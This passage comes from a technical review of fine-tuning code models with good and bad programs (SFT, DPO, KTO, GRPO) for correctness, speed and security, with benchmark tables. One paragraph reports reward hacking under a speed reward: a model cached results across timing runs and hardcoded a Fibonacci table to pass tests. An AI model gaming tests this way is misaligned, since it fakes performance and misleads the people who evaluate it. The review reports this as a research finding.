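SFT alone produced 70% to 79% of the gain from DPO, so most of the improvement came from the good programs. DPO's lead over SFT was only three to six of the 164 problems, which could be chance on any one model. But DPO also beat SFT on all three models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and on versions of both benchmarks with more tests. DPO therefore won all 12 comparisons, though they overlap heavily. KTO also learned from bad programs, but it beat SFT in only seven of the 12.

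Wrong labels were harmful. After training on pairs chosen at random, the 1.3B model solved about a third fewer problems than before. The loss also contained an SFT term, so the model was imitating randomly chosen programs as well as learning false comparisons, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Milder labelling errors also mattered. DPO brought the 1.3B model to 37.2% when Zhang and colleagues ranked programs by the number of tests passed, and to 34.8% when they required the preferred program to pass every generated test. SFT on CodeDPO's best programs reached 39.0%, so choosing good programs accurately helped more than adding bad ones.

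On problems that models solved both before and after CodeDPO training, their programs ran on average 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast after training as before, and 20% to 45% of the programs became at least 10% faster. Zhang and colleagues compared these speeds only with those of the starting models, so the results don't show whether SFT on the fast programs would have increased speed as much.

### Why a later experiment found the opposite

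The choice of model can't easily explain the disagreement, because both teams trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the 1.3B model had a pass@5 of 8.6% before training, 9.6% after SFT and 8.0% after DPO. The 6.7B model went from 17.8% to 22.0% with SFT and to 18.6% with DPO.

The two teams use the name DPO for different losses, which explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues add a weighted SFT term for the preferred program, which counteracts plain DPO's tendency to lower that program's probability. Yin and colleagues use DPO without this term. Their closest equivalents are SFT followed by DPO and their combined loss, APO, but neither beat SFT on correctness for any model, so the SFT term can't be the whole explanation.

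The data also differed. Yin and colleagues had fewer than 4,000 pairs but could check programs with the problems' own tests. Zhang and colleagues had many more tasks, but their preferred programs were only probably correct. SFT trains a model to imitate faulty programs as readily as sound ones, while a comparison can still be useful if the preferred program is merely the better of the two. Negative examples may therefore have added more for Zhang and colleagues, because their positive examples were less reliable.

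The two teams also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues had each model write one program by always choosing the most probable next token. Yin and colleagues sampled five programs and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. DPO's squeezing effect can lower the second measure because it moves probability towards the answers that are already most probable. Suppose a model's most probable answer is wrong, but 20% of its samples are correct. Five samples then include a correct program 67% of the time. If squeezing cuts the 20% to 5%, the 67% falls to 23%. The first measure doesn't change, because the most probable answer is wrong in both cases.

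Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, while Yin and colleagues trained for at most five. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Choosing pairs when the tests may be wrong

CodeDPO uses a separate model to write its programs and tests, while in Liu, Zhang and colleagues' (2024) *DSTC* the model being trained writes both. *DSTC* runs every program against every test. The preferred answer combines the program that passed the most tests with the hardest test it passed, which is the one that the fewest programs passed. The dispreferred answer combines the easiest test that at least one program failed with the weakest program that failed it. In CodeDPO's small example, program A with test 2 would be the preferred answer, and program C with test 1 would be the dispreferred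 one.

Each answer consists of the program, a sentence saying that the program should satisfy the test, and the test. This format keeps the label true even if the test is wrong, because the preferred program passes its attached test and the dispreferred one does not.

Liu and colleagues checked the pairs with tests written by a much larger model with 236 billion parameters. They report how often each program was correct and how often the preferred program passed while the other failed. The remaining rows below follow from those figures.

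| | Ordinary pairs | DSTC pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred program is correct | 26.2% | 36.9% |
| Both are correct | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Both are faulty | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Only the dispreferred program is correct | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Reversed pairs were rare even without DSTC. Pairs with no difference in correctness were a larger problem. In nearly half of DSTC's pairs, the model learned to prefer one faulty program to another.

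Even so, the selection helped. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct solved 72.0% of HumanEval before this training, 70.1% after ordinary DPO and 62.8% after ordinary KTO. With DSTC's pairs, it solved 74.4% after DPO and 73.8% after KTO. The DPO score was 71.3% without the selection step and 72.0% without the attached tests. On MBPP, however, ordinary DPO did slightly better than DPO with DSTC, at 76.9% against 76.4%.

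StarCoder2-15B-Instruct had already been through SFT on answers to the same instructions, so DSTC added something that this SFT had not. The gain was small, though, at four more HumanEval problems solved with DPO. Further SFT on the programs that DSTC selected as good examples might have produced some of the same gain, but Liu and colleagues didn't try it.

### Penalising only the faulty lines

Even a correctly labelled pair doesn't show which part of the bad program is wrong. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this with pairs taken from debugging, and their method was later renamed Target-DPO. They had GPT-4o write a task, a program and tests. If the program failed, GPT-4o was given the error message and tried again, up to five times. The share of programs that passed rose from 36.7% at the first attempt to 67.5% at the end.

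The preferred program is the version that finally passed, and the dispreferred one is an earlier failed version. An algorithm marks the lines of the failed version that are missing from the passing one. In the paper's example, a function for sample variance divides by the number of values, n, instead of n − 1, and only that line needs to change. Wu and colleagues had 59,302 pairs left after removing those that differed only in comments, formatting or variable names, along with other unsuitable pairs.

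Their loss is DPO with a restricted penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, r_\theta(x, y^+) - \beta \sum_{t \in D^-} r_t\right)\right]$$

As in KTO, $r_\theta$ measures how much training has changed a program's log-probability relative to the reference model. $r_t$ is the same measure for the token at position $t$ of the failed program, and $D^-$ is the set of token positions on the marked lines. The rest of the failed program no longer appears in the loss. Marking whole lines is still fairly coarse. The body of the wrong-column lookup is a single line, so the loss would penalise `SELECT * FROM users` along with the mistaken `city`.

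The restriction also makes the model learn more from the good program. Under plain DPO, the tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both programs, so they cancel out and the model learns nothing from them. With the restriction, they no longer cancel, and the loss raises their probability much as SFT would. Some of the method's benefit could therefore come from better use of the good program.

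Wu and colleagues ran SFT on the corrected programs alone, which is the comparison needed to judge this. The table averages their results on HumanEval, MBPP and the stricter versions of both.

| | CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7% | 63.6% |
| SFT on the corrected programs | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| DPO that penalises the whole failed program | 75.5% | 63.1% |
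| DPO that penalises only the marked lines | 82.2% | 81.8% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model, both DPO losses also include an SFT term.

SFT again produced most of the gain, and penalising the marked lines added about 1.4 points on each model. Penalising whole programs was much worse than using no negatives. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it eliminated a gain of nearly 17 points, even though the loss still contained an SFT term for the same corrected programs.

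CodeDPO also penalised whole programs and included an SFT term, but its negative examples still helped. Each of its pairs contained separate attempts at a task, whereas debugging produces two nearly identical versions of one program. Razin and colleagues' analysis of likelihood displacement suggests that nearly identical pairs are especially prone to it.

The penalty worked only when it was narrow. When Wu and colleagues extended it to one or two lines on either side of the marked lines, CodeQwen's average fell from 82.2% to 76.4%. They also tried limiting what the model learned from the good examples to the changed lines, and it lost its basic ability to write programs.

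Scores also rose on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many software libraries. On one version of its hardest problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 16.2% to 29.7%. Wu and colleagues give no SFT result for this benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from SFT. On the easier benchmarks, SFT accounted for more than 90% of this model's gain.

### Testing one function at a time

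A more direct way to locate a mistake is to test each part of a program separately, as Nechnech, Kim and colleagues did in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026). They had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite known solutions as several smaller functions, then had a strong code model write tests for each function. They removed the code inside the functions, leaving only their names, inputs and descriptions, and had the model being trained fill them in eight times.

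To label a function, they placed it in the known solution, where every other function was correct, and ran its tests. Their loss adds these labels to ordinary KTO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{program}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{function}}$$

The first term is KTO on the whole program, and the second applies the same idea to each tested function. If a program has three correct functions and one faulty one, the first term lowers the probability of all four. The second raises it for the three correct functions and lowers it further for the faulty one.

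The functions labelled faulty were usually the cause of a program's failure. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both functions labelled faulty and functions labelled correct. When they replaced the functions labelled faulty with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs were repaired. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%.

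Training on labels from a language model gave worse results than training on labels from the tests. The model, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled 94.1% of the functions that failed the tests as faulty, but it also labeled 47.8% of those that passed as faulty.

The gains in writing correct code were much smaller than the accuracy of the labels might suggest. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on the two hardest benchmarks:

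| | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Target-DPO | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO with function labels | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The paper reports relative improvements over KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, which are 1.3 and 1.1 points in absolute terms. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the 1.3-point gain is a difference of two problems. On the two other models, the difference was one problem. The method still beat KTO on both benchmarks in each of three repeated runs, which makes it less likely that the gains are due to luck alone.

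Much of this gain depended on programs that passed all their tests even though they contained a function that failed its own tests. Training with whole-program labels can only reward such a program, whereas function labels allow the failing function to be penalised. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored cases where the two kinds of label disagreed, the result on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as for ordinary KTO.

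The comparisons didn't include SFT. For the Qwen models, the training data also contained 5,018 known solutions as positive examples, so we can't tell from the results how much of the total gain came from good code.

### Learning from a model's own passes and failures

In most of these experiments, the good programs came from another model or a known solution, so they could teach the trained model something new. On-policy learning uses good and bad programs written by the model itself. A developer can fine-tune the model only on the programs that pass, or also train it to avoid those that fail, as reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO do.

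At first, training that only raises the probability of passing samples pushes the model in the same direction as training that only lowers the probability of failing ones. Suppose the model can give one passing answer or two failing ones, with a separate adjustable score for each. The table shows the average change in each score under each approach, with a step size of 1.

| Answer | Probability | Raising passes only | Lowering failures only |
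|---|---|---|---|
| Passing program | 0.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Failing program A | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Failing program B | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

For example, if the model writes the passing program 20% of the time, and training raises that program's score by 0.8 each time, the average rise across all samples is 0.16. The columns match because raising every sampled answer equally would change nothing on average, so raising the passes must have the same average effect as lowering the failures.

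The two approaches diverge when training makes many updates on a limited sample. If only one of 20 programs passes, SFT keeps making that program, including its arbitrary variable names and layout, more probable and other correct programs less probable. SFT never directly uses the 19 failures, which contain information about many different mistakes.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on code in *PLUM*. They used GPT-4 to write tests for about 1,000 programming instructions and sampled 20 programs per instruction from each model. They counted programs that passed every test as positive examples and those that ran but failed a test as negative. They then trained one version of each model by SFT on the positive examples, and others by DPO or KTO on both kinds. The SFT and KTO versions used the same positive examples. The results are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and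 their stricter versions.

| Model | Before training | SFT on passing programs | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9% | 58.2% | 64.7% | 65.9% |

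(The paper prints 77.4% for DPO on DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, but the four scores behind it average 74.9%.)

SFT lowered the results of four of the six models, while KTO raised all six and beat SFT on every one. Most of the gain in CodeDPO and *IterPref* came from the good programs, but here the good programs alone produced almost no gain, probably because the models could already write them and the Magicoder and OpenCodeInterpreter models had also seen the same instructions in earlier fine-tuning. *Code-Optimise* (2024), which also used self-generated programs, found that DPO improved correctness more than SFT did.

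The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of negative examples, because KTO also measures the model against a reference model, and its push on each example levels off. Plain SFT has neither restraint, which could explain some of the 6.7-point drop on OpenCodeInterpreter-CL. That drop looks more like the result of overtraining than of a lack of bad examples. Running KTO on the passing programs alone would have separated the two effects.

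Zhang, Diao and colleagues also varied the source of the training programs, using KTO throughout. The four models they trained averaged 71.7% before training, 75.6% after training on their own programs, and between 73.5% and 74.7% after training on programs from four other models, depending on the source. Larger source models did not give better results, as programs from the 22- and 33-billion-parameter models led to the two lowest averages.

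Artificial mistakes, made by altering the model's own passing programs (for instance by swapping two arguments or shifting a loop by one), were the only kind that did harm on average. Training on them gave an average of 69.0% and left all four models worse than before. As with Wu and colleagues' debugging pairs, the good and bad programs were almost identical and the loss penalised the whole bad program. At the other extreme, negatives that didn't run at all also did worse in most cases than negatives that ran but failed a test.

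Reinforcement learning normally draws fresh samples as the model changes, but these experiments sampled programs only once. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues repeated the sampling during training, two models solved zero to three more of 180 LeetCode problems than with a single round of sampling.

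## Efficiency: learning to prefer faster programs

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a slow program can pass every test, and nothing in the text of a fast program marks it as fast. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two correct functions that sort a list. On 100 tests, one takes 5,714 milliseconds and the other takes 121. SFT treats both alike, as correct answers to imitate.

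A developer can train only on the fastest program available for each task, which may not be the fastest possible. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* that proving no faster program exists is often infeasible. Timing is also noisy. To get stable figures, *Code-Optimise* ran each program 50 times and accepted the result only if the standard deviation was at most a tenth of the mean. Otherwise, it ran the program another 50 times, repeating this up to 1,000 times. It carried out the whole procedure five times and averaged the results. Like Yin and colleagues, Feng and colleagues counted processor instructions instead of timing programs. They also used demanding inputs, because a good and a bad sorting method take about equally long on ten numbers.

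### Scoring speed against human solutions

A time in milliseconds means little by itself, because tasks and computers differ. Du and colleagues therefore introduced a score called Beyond, which places a program between the slowest and fastest human solutions to the same task:

$$p = \frac{\max(R) - \text{clip}(r, \min(R), \max(R))}{\max(R) - \min(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the set of running times of the human solutions and $r$ is the running time of the model's program. The clip function replaces any time outside the human range with the nearest end of that range. A program that fails its tests gets zero, and Beyond is the average of $p$ over all programs.

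Suppose five human solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,100 milliseconds, and the model's program takes 200. Its score is (1,100 − 200) / (1,100 − 100), or 90%. Du and colleagues describe the score as a percentile, but this program is faster than only one of the five solutions. The score matches the percentile only when human running times are spread evenly between the fastest and slowest, as the researchers assume. A single very slow human solution can therefore give most programs a high score.

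Because failures count as zero, Beyond can also rise when a model writes more correct programs that are no faster than before. Dividing Beyond by the pass rate gives the average score of the passing programs, which separates speed from correctness. If 60% of a model's programs pass and its Beyond score is 45%, the passing programs average 75%.

### Comparing SFT with DPO on fast and slow programs

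*Mercury* contains 1,889 Python tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Du and colleagues kept 256 for evaluation and trained ten models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. For each task, they used the fastest human solution for SFT and the five pairs of solutions with the largest differences in running time for DPO. The table shows five of the models and the average of all ten, with pass rates calculated from the paper's counts of passing programs.

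| Pass rate / Beyond | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 43.1% / 33.4% | 48.0% / 34.0% | 48.8% / 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 64.7% / 48.3% | 65.9% / 49.4% | 68.4% / 49.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 61.7% / 49.2% | 64.1% / 47.9% | 69.8% / 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 67.0% / 48.5% | 55.6% / 38.3% | 72.3% / 66.5% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 57.9% / 42.4% | 48.5% / 36.9% | 72.0% / 63.9% |
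| Average of ten models | 54.3% / 41.1% | 52.7% / 38.1% | 59.5% / 47.6% |

SFT lowered Beyond on seven of the ten models, even though it trained on the fastest solutions. DPO beat SFT on nine of the ten. On the four models with at least 13 billion parameters, DPO also raised the average score of passing programs, from between 72% and 80% to between 84% and 92%. On the six smaller models, that average rose for three and fell for three, so most of DPO's benefit there came from writing correct programs more often.

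SFT's poor results on the largest models seem to reflect a problem with correctness as well as speed. Of DeepSeek-Coder 33B's 1,280 programs, 119 ran but gave a wrong answer before SFT, and 276 did afterward. Du and colleagues suspect that SFT made the models lose some of what they had learned. They also used twice the learning rate for SFT as for DPO and didn't tune either method extensively, so SFT with a lower learning rate might have done less damage.

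*Code-Optimise* tested the same question with programs that the models had written themselves. It sampled 100 programs for each of 384 basic Python problems from four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It ran SFT on either all the correct programs or the fastest 25% of them. It also ran DPO on pairs of quick and slow programs, pairs of passing and failing programs, and both kinds together.

SFT generally made the models' programs slower. DPO on quick-slow pairs reduced running times by up to 6% on MBPP, the source of the training problems, and by up to 3% on HumanEval, without reducing correctness. Pass-fail pairs worked best for correctness on HumanEval but gave somewhat slower programs. Using both kinds of pair improved speed and correctness, but quick-slow pairs alone did better on speed and pass-fail pairs alone did better on correctness.

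DPO also shortened programs by up to 48% on MBPP, while SFT made them longer, often by adding example calls or tests. The researchers suggest that SFT reinforced verbosity already present in the models' own samples. When a model is trained only on its own samples, selecting the fastest ones may not remove a trait that fast and slow programs share.

Training on pairs helped less consistently in other experiments. CodeDPO made programs faster, but for most of Yin and colleagues' models, adding DPO after SFT changed Efficient@5 by only one or two problems.

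### Teaching speed with better examples

SFT may fail to teach speed because the examples are too slow or too few. *Effi-Code* tested the first possibility by rewriting programs before training on them. A model revised each program over five rounds, using measurements of the time and memory each line used. Discarding tasks without an improvement left 9,451 programs, whose running time averaged 0.31 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for the originals.

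They then ran SFT on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct with either the original or the rewritten programs. On HumanEval problems that all three versions of the model solved, its programs ran in an average of 0.44 seconds before training, 0.45 after SFT on the originals and 0.27 after SFT on the rewritten programs. Its pass@1 was 43.3%, 57.3% and 76.8% respectively. So a model can learn to write faster programs from positive examples if those examples are fast. But the large difference in correctness suggests that the rewritten programs were better in other ways too.

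Adding the original programs as negative examples made little difference to speed. DPO reduced running time by 31%, and ORPO, which combines SFT with a penalty, reduced it by 33%. SFT alone reduced it by 31% to 43%, depending on which problems the researchers compared. DPO and ORPO looked slightly better when compared with human solutions. Their programs ran as fast as the human ones on average, while the SFT model's programs took 9% to 25% longer. But pass@1 was lower, at 55.5% with DPO and 71.3% with ORPO, compared with 76.8% with SFT.

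In *EffiCoder*, a later version of this work, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had several models write candidate programs and kept the most efficient one for each of 65,710 tasks. SFT on this data cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average running time on LeetCode tasks from 0.31 to 0.16 seconds and raised its pass@1 from 44.8% to 57.7%. The researchers also trained models on datasets whose programs ran at different speeds, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the running times of the training programs and those of the programs the models wrote. So *Mercury*'s SFT results can't reflect a general limit on what models learn from positive examples.

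Developers can also tell the model how fast each example is. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, used the ordinary SFT loss but put a goal $g$ in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,g,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, g)\right]$$

In the basic version, the researchers divided programs into five equal groups by Beyond score and used each program's group as the goal. The model learned to write programs whose speed matched the goal. At test time, the researchers always asked for the fastest group.

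The improved version by Li, Dong and colleagues states the goal in words as a minimum score. With thresholds of 60% and 80%, a program scoring 90% becomes an example for both goals, while one scoring 70% becomes an example only for the lower goal. They kept only thresholds above the median, so the model learned from comparisons between good and better programs, without the slowest ones. The method uses no negative examples and doesn't require anyone to build pairs.

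They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 20,000 programs from *Mercury*'s training tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Pass rate | Beyond | Average score of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the fastest 25% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 78% |
| DPO | 67.5% | 49.8% | 74% |
| KTO | 68.5% | 51.2% | 75% |
| SFT with a speed group as the goal | 71.8% | 65.0% | 91% |
| SFT with a minimum score in words | 77.7% | 71.4% | 92% |

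The speed labels alone raised the average score of passing programs from 78% to 91%, with almost no change in correctness. SFT without labels also beat DPO, the reverse of the original *Mercury* result, although Li, Dong and colleagues built the DPO pairs in the same way. Which method wins evidently depends on the model and the training settings. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it shows how the methods rank but not whether each made the model's programs faster. Li, Dong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did better than their method but needed much more computation.

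### Improving a program over several rounds

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to speed up code as programmers often do, by measuring it, changing it and measuring again. In each round, the model receives a task, a program and a measurement of the program's performance, and writes a new version. A separate system runs the new version, and the next round starts with whichever version performed better.

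The data came from LeetCode problems with an average of about 107 human solutions each in Python. Du and colleagues used 984 problems for training and 300 for testing. They started with a general model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained it in three ways:

- For SFT, they put a correct but inefficient program in the prompt and trained the model to write a more efficient one, using 58,833 examples.
- For DPO, they sampled three human solutions, put the middle one in the prompt, and used the best and worst as the preferred and dispreferred answers. This training started from the SFT model and used about 91,000 examples.
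- For GRPO, they first ran SFT on 2,071 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which taught the model to reason before writing a program. The model then made 16 attempts at each prompt and learned from their measured performance.

The SFT model therefore learned from both fast and slow programs. The prompt showed the slow program that the fast one improved on, but training never directly lowered the slow program's probability.

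The reward for GRPO had three parts:

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{correct}} + 0.3\,\tanh\left(\frac{E_{\text{in}} - E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}}}\right)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required format and −1 otherwise. $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for repairing a faulty program, 0.5 for keeping a correct one correct, −0.5 for leaving a faulty one faulty and −1 for breaking a correct one. $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ measure the old and new programs' use of time, memory or both. The last term is zero if the new program fails, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1.

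Suppose a correct program takes two seconds. If the model cuts this to half a second, the reward is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.64. If the new version is correct but takes four seconds, the reward is 0.22. A version that no longer works earns −0.3, so even a much slower program earns more than a broken one.

The efficiency scores in these results are true percentiles, meaning the average share of human solutions that the model's programs match or beat. In the earlier example with five human solutions, the 200-millisecond program would score 20% instead of 90%.

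| | Pass@1 | Time | Time and memory combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.0% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| SFT, round 4 | 48.3% | 26.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO, round 4 | 51.7% | 28.5% | 27.9% |
| GRPO, round 4 | 57.0% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| SFT, round 10 | 48.7% | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| GRPO, round 10 | 61.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |

DPO stayed ahead of SFT, but both levelled off after a few rounds. The GRPO model kept improving. Over the full set of rounds, its pass@1 rose from 47% to 62% and its efficiency score from 31% to 45%. (The text of the paper describes the 45% as the combined score, but its results table shows that it is the score for time.)

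If failed programs count as zero here too, passing programs from both the SFT and DPO models ran faster than about 55% of human solutions at round four, compared with 72% for GRPO. DPO's small lead over SFT on time therefore came from solving more tasks, while the GRPO model also wrote faster programs. DPO did improve the passing programs on time and memory combined.

GRPO benefited most from the measurements. Removing them lowered its time score at round four by 6.7 points, compared with 1.2 for SFT and 1.1 for DPO. Its results were also more extreme. After eight rounds, its programs were faster than every human solution on 8% of the tasks, up from 0.7% for the untrained model, but slower than all of them on 7.3%, up from 0.3%.

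Du and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to learning from live feedback. That is plausible, but the three models also differed in other ways. Only the GRPO model learned from Gemini's reasoning. Its training also updated all the model's parameters and made 20 passes through the data, while SFT and DPO each made one pass and trained only a small set of added parameters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning from failures.

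### Getting programs right before making them fast

Pairs of correct programs that differ only in speed don't train a model to stay correct. Feng and colleagues measured the resulting loss of correctness by varying the mix of DPO pairs. They sampled 100 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, then built some pairs from a correct and an incorrect program and others from a fast and a slow correct program. They also tried SFT on the model's fastest correct programs and two similar reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO.

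The table gives results on *Mercury* and on EvalPerf, where the speed score is the share of reference solutions that a program outruns.

| Pass rate / speed score | EvalPerf | *Mercury* |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% / 77.6% | 77.2% / 74.8% |
| SFT on the fastest programs | 79.2% / 77.9% | 83.2% / 66.4% |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2% / 84.6% | 87.1% / 71.5% |
| DPO, half correctness and half speed pairs | 81.9% / 87.6% | 85.5% / 72.2% |
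| DPO, speed pairs only | 74.7% / 84.8% | 77.3% / 72.2% |
| GRPO | 81.4% / 84.0% | 87.5% / 79.2% |
| RLOO | 82.5% / 82.0% | 89.9% / 76.0% |
| DPO mostly on correctness, then RLOO | 84.3% / 88.8% | 90.8% / 79.0% |

SFT improved correctness on *Mercury* but made the generated programs slower. Feng and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, the model's few correct answers were mostly slow, brute-force solutions, so it learned a slow method even from the fastest sample.

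Training on speed pairs alone gave pass rates about 10 to 12 points lower than training on correctness pairs alone, and the resulting programs were almost no faster. On average, the model was also slightly less correct than before training, which fits Razin and colleagues' warning about likelihood displacement. More surprisingly, training on correctness pairs alone improved speed on EvalPerf by seven points, compared with ten for the mixed pairs.

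Feng and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They first used DPO with 90% correctness pairs and 10% speed pairs, then RLOO with a reward for speed. Under this reward, a program that fails a test gets 0, the slowest passing program in a group gets 1, and the fastest gets up to 2. The rewards for passing programs depend on the logarithm of their instruction counts. If three passing programs use 1, 2 and 10 million instructions, they get 2, 1.70 and 1. If the slowest uses only 10% more instructions than the fastest, the fastest gets 1.10.

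They chose RLOO because it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step Cursor also removed when training Composer 2. If half of a large group of programs earns 1.00 and the other half earns 1.01 by chance, GRPO gives them scores of −1 and +1. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others, so the scores are about −0.005 and +0.005. GRPO improved speed more quickly during training, but the programs' correctness later declined, while RLOO largely preserved it.

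The two-stage model had the best balance of speed and correctness, but this is only moderate evidence for the order of its stages because Feng and colleagues didn't report training for speed first and correctness second. They also got higher speed scores, 90.8% on EvalPerf and 80.6% on *Mercury*, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without instruction tuning. That model's pass rates were lower, at 78.1% and 88.8%.

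Rewarding speed also encouraged cheating. In an extended version of the paper, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that stored a function's results between repeated timing runs, so later runs had almost nothing to compute. In another case, the model answered a request for Fibonacci numbers with a table of the first 30 or so, which covered the tests but failed on larger inputs. Using either program as the "fast" half of a DPO pair would teach the model to cheat in the same way.

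### How current models perform

Today's strongest models usually write correct programs when asked to speed up software, but they differ greatly in how much faster they make it. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 coding agents 32 working programs from scientific computing and up to eight hours to speed up each one. The score is the average share of running time saved, with zero for an incorrect program, so doubling a program's speed earns 50%.

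| Agent's model | Score | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| Hy3 (lowest score) | 25.5% | 28.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5's score includes three zeros for runs that its provider's safety system stopped. On the other 29 tasks it scored 65.6%.

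Of the 512 results, 472 were correct. GPT-6.1 Terra produced a correct program for all 32 tasks but scored lower than Kimi K3, which did so for only 28. Excluding the two Claude agents, 125 of the remaining 412 correct programs were less than 1.25 times as fast as the originals.

These agents could time their programs and try again, so the scores don't measure how well a model recognises fast code without running it. Much of the possible speedup also lies outside the code. One unchanged molecular simulation program ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed, depending on how the researchers built and launched it. Yet in a separate analysis, five agents changed the compiler or build settings for only 40 of their 476 final programs.

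Results can also vary with the hardware. *CodegenBench* (2026) compared models on three types of processor and found the worst performance on Sunway, a Chinese architecture with the fewest public code examples. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) tested agents on a single Windows computer and warns that its measured speedups may change with the hardware, the model version or the agent software.

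## Security: learning from vulnerable and repaired code

Fast and slow programs often use quite different methods, but a secure program and a vulnerable one can be identical except for a single value. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, give an example adapted from a real repair on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In simplified form, the secure version is:

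```python
def make_key():
    return RSA.generate(2048)  # vulnerable version: 1024
```

RSA encryption keys should have at least 2,048 bits because shorter ones are easier to break. The secure and insecure versions both run and return a key, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. If a model sees only the secure version, nothing in the example shows that `2048` matters more than the name `make_key`, but comparing the two versions reveals that the key size is the choice that matters.

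### Confining the loss to the changed tokens

He and colleagues' method, SafeCoder, compares the two programs and builds a mask for each, a list with a 1 for every token that differs and a 0 for every token they share. It then adds two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^-_t \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right)$$

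Here $y^+$ is the secure program, $y^-$ is the vulnerable one, and $m^+$ and $m^-$ are their masks. The first loss is SFT on the changed tokens of the secure program, and the second is an unlikelihood loss on those of the vulnerable one. If each number is one token and the model gives `2048` a probability of 0.5 and `1024` a probability of 0.4, the losses are 0.69 and 0.51. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05.

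Without masks, the two losses would conflict on the code before the change, which is the same in both programs. For a shared token with probability $p$, they add up to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is 0.5. If the model gives `RSA` a probability of 0.99, the sum is 4.62, and lowering that probability to 0.5 would cut the sum to 1.39, even though the token is correct. In SafeCoder's data, the changed tokens make up only about 9% of a program on average, so most of the training signal would come from these conflicting losses on shared tokens.

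Masks work less well when a repair only adds code. For example, one common repair inserts a call that strips dangerous scripts from a user's text before a web page displays it. The vulnerable version is missing this call but contains no wrong token to penalise.

### Steering a frozen model with two prefixes

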